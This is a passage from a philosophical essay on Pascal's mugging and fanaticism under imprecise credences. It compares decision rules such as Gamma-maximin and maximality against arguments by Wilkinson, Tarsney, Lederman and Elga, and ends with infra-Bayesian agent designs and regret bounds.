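| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 997 |

An agent using Gamma-maximin refuses the first trade because it would reduce the lower expectation from 1 year to 0.5. If the lower end of the interval were 0.11 instead, each trade would raise the lower expectation by 10%, and the agent would have to accept all 50,000. The agent therefore goes from accepting no trades to accepting every trade as the lower end passes 0.1.

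Maximality leaves all the tickets unranked, since a later ticket is better than an earlier one when s is above 0.1 and worse when s is below 0.1. E-admissibility also permits every ticket, but only because one function sets s at exactly 0.1, which makes every ticket worth one year. Without that function, E-admissibility would permit only the first and last tickets.

An agent that declines to rank the tickets still faces the trilemma. Beckstead and Thomas define timidity with the phrase "no worse than", and if two gambles are unranked, neither is worse than the other. An unranked pair therefore counts as timidity if it stays unranked however large the devil makes the second payoff. In this example, the tickets become ranked once the payoff is large enough. If the devil multiplies the years by 100 each time, a trade is worth at least five times as much as the ticket it replaces, even when s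 is 0.05, and all the rules require it. As with the mugger's promises, only a lower end of zero protects an agent from every offer.

It is also odd to call your refusal timid. Timidity concerns slight falls in probability, but you think a trade might cut your chance of survival by 95%, so refusing it is ordinary caution. If the fall were slight according to every function in your set, the lower end would be close to 1 and you would make the trade. Imprecision gives you a reason to refuse only those trades that might be much worse than the ones in the original story.

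For suffering, the upper end matters instead. Suppose ticket n brings 10ⁿ years of suffering with probability sⁿ. When the upper end is above 0.1, under Gamma-maximin you would trade ticket 50,000 back, one step at a time, for a guaranteed year of suffering, even if the lower end were zero.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues, without assuming expected value theory, that rejecting the fanatical side of the trilemma has even stranger consequences than accepting it. One of its arguments is a version of the devil's chain, which relies on the premise that a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent might happily deny this premise, so he adds other arguments.

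One issue is scale. Suppose an agent won't give up a sure value v for a tiny probability ε of a prize, however large the prize is. Then either it would give up some smaller sure value v′ for a large enough prize at ε, or it wouldn't give up any sure value, however small, for any prize at ε.

In the first case, multiplying every payoff by the same number can change the agent's ranking. Wilkinson finds this hard to accept for moral value, which has no natural unit. In the second case, a series of probabilities can run from ε up to 1 in steps as small as we like. The series must contain two neighbors such that no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small.

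The imprecise rules pass the test of scale, because multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies every expectation by the same number. When the lower probability is zero, Gamma-maximin resembles the second case, since an agent following it won't pay even a penny for any promise. The sudden change then comes between a lower probability of zero and one above zero. Wilkinson is less worried by a jump at zero than by a jump between two positive probabilities, because the impossible and the possible differ in kind. This argument therefore counts more against thresholds for negligible probabilities than against the imprecise defense.

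Wilkinson adds that a theory with jumps between positive probabilities would be hard to use with imprecise credences. Under rules like maximality, an agent that cannot tell which side of a jump it is on would often have no definite ranking of its options.

### Distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

Another group of arguments concerns events that the agent can't affect. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, the agent can create N lives with probability p or n lives with probability q, where p is a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n. The first option is obviously better. Now suppose a distant galaxy will contain n lives in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed.

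| Option | Total lives, probability p | Total lives, probability q | Total lives otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try for N lives | n + N | 0 | 0 |
| Try for n lives | n | n | 0 |

If we include the galaxy, the choice is between n + N lives with probability p and n lives with the slightly higher probability p + q. A timid theory must imply that, in some such case, the first option is not better. What you should do here would then depend on a galaxy you can't influence.

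Russell identifies the principle behind this argument as Separability, which conflicts with stochastic dominance when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. But he proves that a version limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent and still leads to fanaticism. The proof also requires stochastic dominance and an assumption he calls Compensation, that a large enough gain in one part of the world can make up for a loss in another. Russell is unsure what would justify the limited version without also justifying the full one.

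Wilkinson argues that under some theories that reject fanaticism, the better of two options today can depend on how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt. To avoid this, a theory needs Background Independence, the principle that adding a fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes how the options rank.

Wilkinson then turns to the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know much less. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is not better than a safe option when the two are considered alone. But if the right kind of uncertainty about the past is added to both, the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option, so the agent must prefer it. Yet by Background Independence, the agent would no longer prefer the long shot if it learned exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, whatever that was. Wilkinson thinks a rational agent should make the judgment it already knows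 it would make with more information.

The argument here uses what Russell calls Negative Reflection, the principle that if X would not be better than Y whichever answer to a question you learned, then X is not better than Y now. Russell proves that Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so Wilkinson's premises cannot all be true. The conflict again arises because fanaticism ranks some gambles above every prize they could yield. By stochastic dominance, a slightly improved, independent copy of such a gamble is better than the original, but it is no longer better once you know what the copy yielded, which violates Negative Reflection.

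Russell also repairs this argument, by replacing Negative Reflection with the Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two options are equally good when some event doesn't happen, they should be ranked by how good they are when it does. With stochastic dominance, Background Independence and Compensation, this implies fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. The proof also requires Simple Comparability, the assumption that an even chance of a good outcome or a bad one is better than, worse than or exactly as good as nothing. Russell finds neither side's arguments decisive and concludes that every consistent view is strange.

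### What the imprecise rules give up

With known chances and finitely many outcomes, the imprecise rules reduce to expected utility, so they satisfy all of these principles. They also imply fanaticism, which Wilkinson recommends accepting. The rules differ when the probabilities are imprecise. The table assumes that utility is the sum of the value in each part of the world and that the agent has two options.

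| Principle | Gamma-maximin | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Scale doesn't matter | Keeps | Keep |
| Background Independence | Keeps | Keep |
| Separability, with finitely many outcomes | Gives up | Keep |
| Sure Thing Principle | Gives up | Keep |
| Negative Reflection | Gives up | Give up |
| Comparability when chances are unknown | Keeps | Give up |

Gamma-maximin violated Separability when a second Operator's gift turned a threat into a promise and reversed Pascal's choice. It violated the Sure Thing Principle when Pascal planned, before a coin toss, to refuse the threat, but had to pay once the coin landed heads.

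Levi's pair of opposite bets, which each win $55 or lose $45, shows why all three rules violate Negative Reflection. Under all three rules, tossing a fair coin to choose a bet is better than declining. But after the toss, neither bet is better than declining under any of the rules. An expected utility maximizer with unbounded utility also violates Negative Reflection, but only for gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

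Wilkinson's and Russell's arguments therefore don't show that an imprecise agent must pay a mugger when its lower probability for the mugger's claim is zero. Gamma-maximin violates the principles that would extend fanaticism from known chances to that claim, and the permissive rules avoid the conclusion by leaving the options unranked. But violating the Sure Thing Principle or Negative Reflection has drawbacks even when no mugger is involved.

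### Small shifts in middling probabilities

Tarsney points out that real long shots rarely look like the devil's tickets. When you decide whether to vote, your candidate has some middling chance of winning even without you, and your vote raises it very slightly. The alternative might be an hour of television, which makes your life a little better whoever wins. Efforts to prevent human extinction have the same structure.

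The expected value calculation is the same for such choices as for a simple long shot. A 2% chance of 100 has an expected value 1 higher than a certain gain of 1. A 51% chance of 100 also has an expected value 1 higher than a 49% chance of 100 plus a certain gain of 1. Tarsney argues that anyone who finds it fanatical to chase tiny probabilities should feel the same about chasing tiny differences between middling ones.

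Imprecision about the middling probability makes no difference. Suppose your candidate's chance of winning without your vote could be anything from 40% to 60%, and your vote raises that chance by one in 10 million under every credence function. If a win is worth V and the hour of television is worth c, voting is better by V/10,000,000 − c under every function. Gamma-maximin ranks the options the same way, because both have their lowest expected value at 40%.

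Only imprecision about the size of the shift can matter. Tarsney notes that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, any choice might have substantial and almost equal chances of causing and preventing a catastrophe. If an agent's credal set includes both positive and negative shifts, the permissive rules allow the agent to act or not, however much is at stake.

### Tarsney's theorem

Anti-fanaticism, in Tarsney's sense, is stronger than the denial of fanaticism because it requires the opposite preference. In its general form, it requires that, for some improvement and some small probability p, an agent prefer adding the improvement to every outcome over shifting a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better. A corresponding requirement applies to bad outcomes.

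Tarsney proves that this conflicts with three very weak assumptions:

- Acyclicity: an agent's strict preferences never form a loop.
- Minimal dominance: if one outcome is better than another, the agent prefers getting the better one for certain.
- Every outcome could be better, and every outcome could be worse.

To illustrate the proof, suppose there are three equally likely states, the improvement is one more year of happy life, and the agent always prefers the extra year to any shift in probability of one-third or less.

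| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.33 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The baseline gives 0 years in state 1 and 4 years in the others. P₀ raises the 0 to 4, which shifts a probability of one-third from the worse outcome to the better one. P₁ instead adds a year in every state, so the anti-fanatic prefers P₁ to P₀. For the same reason, the anti-fanatic prefers P₂ to P₁ and P₃ to P₂. But P₀ gives four years for certain and P₃ gives only three, so minimal dominance requires preferring P₀ to P₃, which completes a loop of preferences.

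The proof works for any number of states, so the shift in each step can be much smaller than one-third. With a million states, each step involves a probability of one in a million, and the loop has a million steps. Tarsney accepts that such a long loop would be hard to exploit, which makes giving up acyclicity a slightly less serious drawback, but he still considers it a very serious one.

An agent that uses an imprecise rule with known chances and values each year equally avoids the loop. It refuses the first step because each step lowers the expected number of years. The theorem is a problem for anyone who hoped that imprecise credences would make it irrational to chase small probabilities in general.

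### Preferences with gaps

To get from the theorem to even a weak form of fanaticism, Tarsney has to assume that preferences are transitive and complete, so that the agent ranks every pair of options. If an agent with such preferences found each option in the table at least as good as the one before, it would have to find P₃ at least as good as P₀. It must therefore strictly prefer some option to the next one, and at that step it favors the shift in probability over the sure improvement.

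Tarsney is inclined to reject completeness. He recommends that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive allow preferences with gaps, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. An agent with such preferences could choose sure improvements for a long time if it kept track of its earlier choices and refused the step that would leave it with P₃.

Under maximality, credal sets produce such gaps when the mugger's lower probability is zero. But Tarsney's options have known chances, so if the agent has a single utility function, every probability function in its credal set ranks them the same way and there are no gaps. The agent is fanatical about these options if its utility is unbounded. Any gaps between them would have to come from something other than the credal set.

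An agent could compare gambles by stochastic dominance instead of expected utility. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that stochastic dominance leaves some options unranked even when the probabilities are precise. It leaves every pair of the devil's tickets unranked, because the earlier ticket has a better chance of giving at least one year and the later ticket has a better chance of giving its own larger prize. Increasing the later prize would not change this, so the rule is timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition when used alone.

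An agent could instead use a set of utility functions and rank one option above another only if it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose the set contains two functions. The first gives y years a utility of y, and the second gives them a utility of y/(y + 1), which is always less than 1.

| Ticket | Expected years | Expected value of y/(y + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
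| 1 | 9.99 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 997 | 0.99601 |
| 4 | 9,960 | 0.99591 |
| 50,000 | about 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ | about 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

Both functions favor the first three trades, so the agent must make them. After that the functions disagree, so the agent may stop or continue. It doesn't have to prefer the last ticket to the certain year, or the reverse. This is the kind of preference Tarsney recommends, and it seems a sensible response to the devil.

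It still counts as timid, because the second function ranks ticket 3 above any payoff at ticket 4's probability, by a margin of about one in a million. It also has a milder version of the problem with distant galaxies. An agent that applied similar functions to the total number of lives would be required to choose the obviously better option if it considered only nearby lives, but might only be permitted to choose it if it also counted the lives in a distant galaxy.

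### Lederman's result

Sets of utility functions raise a further problem when some outcomes are themselves unranked. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between making no trade and giving up two oranges for four apples, or between making no trade and giving up two apples for four oranges. Should the consumer want a gamble with an even chance of each trade?

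On average, the gamble gives one more apple and one more orange, which the consumer would certainly prefer to no change. But the consumer will get only one of the two trades, and prefers neither to no change. The case against preferring the gamble relies on a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance: an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

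Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, never change which is preferred. The proof assumes that the consumer values gambles involving only apples or only oranges at their averages. It then has four steps:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as no change, and so is the same gamble with oranges. By Independence, an even mixture of the two gambles is also as good as no change.
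2. Improve the mixture by adding four oranges to the outcome that loses four apples, and four apples to the outcome that loses four oranges. The mixture is now better than no change.
3. Two of the four outcomes now gain four apples, and one of these also loses four oranges. Together they are worth a gain of four apples and a loss of two oranges. The other two outcomes are worth the reverse.
4. By Independence, an even chance of the two original trades is therefore better than no change. Negative Dominance denies this, because neither trade is better than no change.

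A set of utility functions satisfies Independence, so under these assumptions it must violate Negative Dominance. Lederman also constructs a theory that satisfies Negative Dominance but violates Independence, and shows that it is consistent with stochastic dominance. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) applies sets of utility functions to populations of different sizes, and notes that the framework follows from weak and attractive axioms.

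The result does not apply directly to the devil's tickets, because nobody doubts that more happy years are better than fewer. Preferences that rank every outcome can satisfy both of Lederman's principles even if they leave some gambles unranked. The result doesn't apply directly to an ordinary credal set either, since a single utility function ranks every outcome. But a similar conflict arises if we treat uncertain bets as the prizes. In Levi's example, the permissive rules rank the coin toss above declining, although they rank neither bet above declining. They therefore satisfy Independence but violate Negative Dominance for such prizes. Gamma-maximin violates both, because it ranks declining strictly above each bet but still ranks the coin toss above declining.

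Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn Negative Dominance into an argument against gaps in the ranking of outcomes. Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and that a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. A coin toss decides the lives of two people:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One artist, one banker | The same, with the roles reversed |
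| 2 | Two slightly happier artists | Two bankers |

In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of either career, but the artist's life is slightly better in the second. The second lottery is therefore better for each person, so it seems better overall. Yet neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first lottery.

Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparable lives should reject Negative Dominance. They find this most natural for someone who sees incomparability as indeterminacy among several complete rankings, each of which would favor the second lottery. Someone who treats a credal set as a committee can say something similar about Levi's bets, because every member prefers the coin toss to declining, even though neither bet on its own has every member's support.

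## Repeated offers to an agent that is permitted but not required to pay

Maximality and E-admissibility often permit Pascal either to pay the mugger or to refuse, but he still has to choose. Suppose his credence that the mugger is honest ranges from 0 to 10⁻¹⁴, his wallet is worth one happy day, and the mugger promises 10¹⁵ happy days. The promise's expected value then ranges from 0 to 10 happy days, so both rules permit him to pay or refuse.

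Suppose the mugger returns every day with the same offer, and Pascal's wallet has been refilled each time. The mugger says he will deliver all the rewards after Pascal's death, so Pascal learns nothing from having paid before. Each new payment is permissible for the same reason as the first, and the rules never require Pascal to stop. After n payments he has lost n days, and n can be as large as the mugger likes. Pascal does little better if he meets a different mugger each time. If he pays a million of them, the chance that even one is honest is at most one in 100 million under every probability function in his set.

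If the rewards were due at once, each broken promise would be evidence that the mugger is dishonest. If each one cut the odds of honesty tenfold, then after two failures the promise would be worth at most 0.1 days, and both rules would require Pascal to refuse. But the mugger could keep the next payment permissible by promising ten times as much after each failure.

An agent with a precise credence of 10⁻¹⁴ would have to make all of these payments, whereas Pascal's credences allow him to stop at any point but never require him to.

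### Judging each offer alone or as part of a plan

Both rules permit Pascal to pay every time, even if he considers all the offers together. Suppose he knows that he will meet the mugger 100 times. Paying every time has an expected value between −100 and 900 days, and refusing every time has an expected value of 0. Each plan is better under some function, so both rules permit either. They also permit any number of payments in between, because every plan has an expected value of 0 under the function that gives the mugger a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. If the mugger instead makes 100 separate threats of 10¹⁵ days, always paying costs 100 days and always refusing costs between 0 and 1,000 days in expectation, so both plans are again permissible.

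Planning does help when the mugger demands many payments to avert a single harm. Suppose he will take away 10¹⁵ days unless Pascal pays one day at each of the next 20 meetings. Considered alone, each payment seems to avert an expected loss of up to 10 days. But Pascal must give up 20 days to make all the payments, and making only some of them doesn't avert the harm. Under every function, refusing at the start is therefore better than any plan that involves paying.

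It also helps when a series of trades would bring Pascal back to where he began. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe an agent that has no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly improved B, but prefers the improved B to B. It may swap A for B, pay a little for the improvement, and then swap back to A. Here is a version for the mugger, who also sells a voucher for a treat worth half a day:

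| Trade | Change in expected days |
|---|---|
| Wallet for the mugger's promise | −1 to 9 |
| 0.4 days for the voucher | 0.1 |
| Promise and unused voucher for the wallet | −9.5 to 0.5 |

The first and third trades are permissible, and the second is required. Pascal ends up with his wallet but has lost 0.4 days, and the mugger can start again. No single credence would justify the whole cycle, because the first trade requires a high probability that the mugger is honest and the third requires a low one. A commenter on *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, a 2026 forum post, notes that an agent with imprecise credences can act on one probability function in one decision and another in the next.

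Under every function, going through the cycle is a worse plan than keeping the wallet. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which has an agent choose among whole plans so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, cite the rule to show that an agent with imprecise credences can avoid such losses. In the comments, they agree that an agent that replans at every step could still be inconsistent. To avoid this, it must also reject plans that were worse than some alternative from its earlier point of view.

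With this addition, Pascal is not permitted to make the third trade, since he would end up worse off than if he had never traded. But he is still permitted to make the first trade and stop there, giving the mugger his wallet in exchange for a promise. The rule therefore protects him from sure losses but not from the original mugging.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to permissive rules is that they let an agent pass up a sure gain. Elga imagines two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows that it will be offered the second bet immediately after the first, and that its opinion about H won't change in between. Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true.

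Suppose the agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. If the agent judges each bet alone, maximality and E-admissibility permit it to refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee a $5 gain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, but admits he has no further argument for that premise. Levi accepted that his own theory permits it.

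Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. An agent could bet according to the midpoint of its interval, here 45%. But then it would set an exact price of $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If the evidence can fix an exact price, there is little reason to deny that it can fix an exact probability. Alternatively, refusing the first bet could narrow the agent's interval to 60% to 80%, which would make it accept the second. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, an agent would become more confident of rain just by choosing to wear a poncho.

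The agent could instead plan to take the second bet if it refuses the first, or avoid irrational sequences of choices as well as irrational individual choices. Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. The second bet offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she has refused the first, so Elga thinks rationality must treat the two situations alike. A bare rule against breaking plans would be no more plausible than "Don't break mirrors!"

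This last objection seems too quick, because Sally's total winnings depend on both choices and she can see in advance that refusing both bets is a mistake. In a 2026 forum discussion of Elga's paper, a commenter suggests that she should accept the first bet because that rules out refusing both, whereas refusing it leaves some chance that she will refuse the second as well. By similar reasoning, Pascal should decline the first trade in the mugger's cycle.

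### Chandler's reply

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the value of the first choice depends on what the agent expects to do next. An agent using Gamma-maximin can work backward from the second choice. If it has taken the first bet, it would take the second, because the two together guarantee $5, while the first alone has a lower expectation of −$5. If it has refused the first bet, it would refuse the second too, because the second alone has a lower expectation of −$7.50, and it would end up with nothing. It therefore takes both bets.

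Chandler proves that Gamma-maximin never leads an agent to refuse both bets, whatever its interval for H, if the agent knows its own credal set and is certain that its opinion of H won't change, that it will remember its first choice, and that it will choose rationally the second time. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to demand more than this.

Maximality and E-admissibility fail even this weaker test. In Chandler's example, the credal set has one function that is certain of H and one that is certain H is false, and the agent thinks it equally likely to take or refuse the second bet, whatever it does first. Under the function that is certain of H, refusing the first bet is worth $7.50 and accepting it is worth −$2.50, so the agent may refuse. It may then refuse the second bet because the other function expects that bet to lose. (Chandler's calculation uses the other function for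 the first bet too, but that function favors accepting it.)

Neither the objection nor the reply shows that Pascal should pay. Refusing both of Elga's bets is a mistake because taking both guarantees a gain, but every mugger might be lying, so paying them all does not guarantee one. The objection would carry over only if Pascal knew something that guaranteed a gain, such as that exactly one of two muggers was honest. If each offered 10 days for a wallet worth one day, paying both would gain him eight days for certain, yet the permissive rules, applied to each offer separately, would still let him refuse both. An ordinary mugging still raises the more general problem that individually permissible choices can add up to a loss, as in the mugger's cycle.

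### Rules for choosing among permissible options

A designer who wants an agent to refuse muggers reliably could add a rule for choosing between paying and refusing when both are permissible. The table shows the results of four such rules for 100 promises or 100 separate threats of 10¹⁵ days, with the same credence interval from 0 to 10⁻¹⁴.

| Added rule | Payments for 100 promises | Payments for 100 threats |
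|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | About 50 | About 50 |
| Stick to the first choice | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 |
| Use Gamma-maximin among E-admissible options | 0 | 100 |

Keeping the status quo gives the result most people want, at least if Pascal starts with his wallet. As with the earlier baselines, the mugger can get around this by taking the wallet first. An agent that follows this rule also misses opportunities. If it applies the rule to each of Elga's bets in turn, it refuses both and forgoes the $5.

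If Pascal tosses a coin to decide on each offer, a patient mugger can succeed. The chance that Pascal refuses ten offers in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the mugger needs two attempts on average to get a wallet. Over 100 promises, Pascal loses about 50 days if the mugger is lying. Over 100 threats, he loses about 50 days by complying, and the threats he refuses add an expected loss of up to 500 days.

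Sticking to earlier choices, a policy close to one Tarsney suggests for agents with gaps in their preferences, makes the first meeting decisive. But the mugger may change his offer, so the agent needs a rule for what counts as sticking to a choice. One answer is to act only on the probability functions that supported the choice, without changing any beliefs. If Pascal refuses a promise of 10¹⁵ days, he then acts only on probabilities of at most 10⁻¹⁵. He must refuse smaller promises, but a promise of 10¹⁸ days could still have an expected value of up to 1,000 days, so paying becomes permissible again. If he pays the first time, he acts only on probabilities of at least 10⁻¹⁵. He then loses the protection of a lower probability of zero and must accept every larger promise. If he gives the mugger's threats the same probabilities, he must also give in to every larger threat.

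The last rule, Levi's tie-break, leads to the same choices here as Gamma-maximin alone. Pascal refuses every promise but gives in to every threat, losing 100 days in total.

The credal set is the same in every row of the table, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the added rule. The set determines when Pascal may either pay or refuse, which is when the rule applies. With a precise credence of 10⁻¹⁶, he would refuse these promises and threats anyway. But he would have to pay at all 100 meetings if the stakes rose to 10¹⁸ days, and a rule for breaking ties wouldn't help, since there would be no tie. With an imprecise credence whose lower probability is zero, the rule of keeping the status quo lets him refuse however high the stakes are. If the lower probability is positive, that rule protects him only up to the usual threshold.

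### Whether the extreme functions have too much influence

Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Winning isn't enough*, has defended maximality in a series of forum discussions since 2024. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that when the evidence pulls in several directions, it may not justify any particular way of weighing it. If maximality then leaves several options open, an agent can choose among them for other reasons, such as moral constraints, instead of inventing a number. Pascal might refuse on principle to give in to extortion. If his lower probability is zero, that principle would stop the threats at any stake, but maximality alone would not.

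In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* (2024), DiGiovanni asked critics why they objected to maximality. One replied that the rule would leave nearly all options incomparable and therefore permissible. Another preferred to give a single probability and note how much it might change after, say, eight hours of thought.

In a related exchange, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a critic considers a forecast that puts the chance of rain between 10% and 40%. The critic would use 25% if they had no idea which end was better supported. DiGiovanni replies that the reasons for the two ends may not be equally strong even when neither side's are clearly stronger, and that averaging the ends discards this information. He accepts something like the critic's method for coins whose biases are known only to lie within a given range, but thinks most real uncertainty has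 no obvious range to average over.

Mogensen, whose argument about bed nets relies on maximality, shares some of the critics' unease. In comments on a forum *Summary* of his paper, he suggests that maximality gives "too much of a say" in what is permissible to the probability functions on which bed nets do more harm than good.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) develops this complaint. DiGiovanni grants that the boundary of a credal set is vague. Membership is therefore most doubtful for the functions near the boundary, yet under maximality a single one of them can block a verdict that all the others support. The post favors rules whose verdicts change gradually as the boundary moves, such as comparing the midpoints of the options' expected values. DiGiovanni has "some sympathy" for the criticism, but suspects that the midpoints will often be too vague to settle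 anything either.

Another commenter objects that adding the same background prospect to two options can reverse their midpoint ranking. In an example from the discussion, option A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four functions, and option B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1, so A ranks higher. If a prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the same functions is added to both options, the midpoints become −1 for A and 0 for B.

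The critics' complaint applies to the mugging because Pascal's permission to refuse very large promises comes from the functions at the bottom of his interval. If he set aside only the lowest 1% of the interval as too doubtful to count, his lower probability would rise from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶, and he would have to pay for any promise above 10¹⁶ days. Comparing midpoints would be worse. Pascal would have to pay at every meeting, as under minimax regret, whether the mugger promised or threatened 10¹⁵ days.

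## Artificial agents designed with sets of probabilities

Some researchers have built cautious rules like Gamma-maximin into formal designs for learning agents. They give the agent hypotheses that leave some probabilities open, mainly because it has to act in a world too complicated for it to model exactly, rather than to protect it from muggers. The designs are mathematical, and the papers that present them report no tests of language models on muggings or other long shots.

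### Infra-Bayesian agents

The usual guarantees for a Bayesian agent assume that one of its hypotheses is true. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this assumption fails in the real world because the agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses. Each hypothesis must therefore be simpler than the agent, so none can fully describe a world that contains the agent.

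*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents a theory that uses imprecise probability to address this problem. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a whole credal set. The agent assigns no probabilities to the environments within the set, and the true one could be the worst, so it chooses its policy by Gamma-maximin. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction, builds the theory on credal sets and the same worst-case rule.

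An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold an ordinary prior over several hypotheses. Suppose Pascal has three about the mugger:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Lowest probability that the mugger is honest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is lying | Almost 1 | 0 | 0 |
| He is honest | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| Anything is possible | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 1 |

Averaging by weight gives Pascal a lower probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and an upper probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Bostrom's promise of 10¹⁸ days then has a lower expectation of 99 days after subtracting the cost of the wallet, so Pascal pays. He also gives in to a threat of 10¹¹ days, because refusing has a lower expectation of about −10 days. That result comes almost entirely from the hypothesis that anything is possible. If Pascal dropped the hypothesis that the mugger is honest, his lower probability would be zero and he would refuse every promise. But no evidence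 could then raise that probability.

Infra-Bayesianism changes one earlier result about threats. Under Gamma-maximin, Pascal planned before a coin toss to refuse the mugger's threat, but had to pay once the coin landed heads. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* says the theory leads to a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. After heads, Pascal would therefore still count what he could have gained on tails. That offsets what he could lose by refusing, so he would still refuse. Without a coin toss, nothing offsets the possible loss, so he would pay.

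Kosoy also says the theory solves counterfactual mugging, a different puzzle about whether to pay someone who would have rewarded you if a coin had landed the other way.

### What a regret guarantee covers

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis, a learning agent chooses among options called arms, and each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. When the agent picks an arm, an adversary may choose any probability distribution in that arm's true credal set, and may base this choice on everything that has happened so far. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights. The expected number of leisure trips is stable, but nobody can predict how residents will divide them between the beach and the cinema.

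The agent's regret after N rounds is N times the best arm's lower expectation, minus the total reward the agent can expect against the worst adversary. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one whose best arm has the highest lower expectation, and repeats that arm until it has learned enough to shrink the set. It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis. Kosoy proves that the algorithm's regret grows roughly in proportion to √N, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

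Such an agent's response to a mugger depends on its hypotheses. Kosoy's theorem requires each credal set to be defined by equations rather than inequalities, because simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. If the only possible outcomes are that the mugger delivers or doesn't, a hypothesis must either fix the probability of delivery or allow every value from 0 to 1. An interval from 0 to 10⁻¹⁴ is possible only if the designer describes the outcomes in more detail.

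If every hypothesis leaves open the probability that the mugger delivers, the agent refuses every offer. If instead there is a hypothesis for each exact probability from 0 to 1, the agent's algorithm starts with the one on which the mugger always delivers, so the agent hands over its wallet. The algorithm has no prior, so it starts there however implausible that hypothesis is. The agent stops paying after enough broken promises. But if a mugger says he will deliver after the agent's death, the agent never sees him break a promise. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent sees the outcome of each round.

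The theorem also assumes that rewards lie within a fixed range, and its bound on regret grows in proportion to that range. If the largest possible reward is D days and the wallet is worth one day, the bound over N rounds is D√N days, leaving out constants and logarithms. An agent that pays a lying mugger in every round loses N days, which exceeds the bound only when N is greater than D². The guarantee therefore rules out paying every time for more than about 100 rounds if D is 10, but allows it for about 10³⁶ rounds if D is 10¹⁸.

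In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove similar results for a broader class of problems, with rewards between 0 and 1. They imagine a robot that can predict how objects will move but not what people will do. Their models can be any closed convex sets of distributions, and several models can be true of the same environment. An algorithm with low regret on every model must do about as well as the most favorable true model allows.

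This helps with the objection that evidence cannot raise a lower probability of zero. Suppose one model allows any probability that the mugger will deliver, and another allows only probabilities of 90% or more. If the mugger delivers nine times out of ten, both models are true, and the agent must eventually learn to pay whenever the more specific model favors paying. But the agent has to make some payments to find this out, and the theorem limits its total losses rather than its response to any single offer. Neither this theorem nor Kosoy's deals separately with tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs.

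### What the credal set adds when rewards have limits

A fixed range of rewards limits what the mugger can offer, whether or not the agent's credences are precise. Suppose nobody can add or remove more than 100,000 happy days, or about 270 years. At Pascal's original credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the largest possible promise has an expected value of 10⁻¹¹ days, less than a microsecond, so Pascal can refuse it without a credal set.

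The credal set makes a difference only when the mugger's claim is much more plausible. With a wallet worth one day, the threshold is a probability of 10⁻⁵:

| Probability that the mugger is honest | Promise of 100,000 days | Threat of 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
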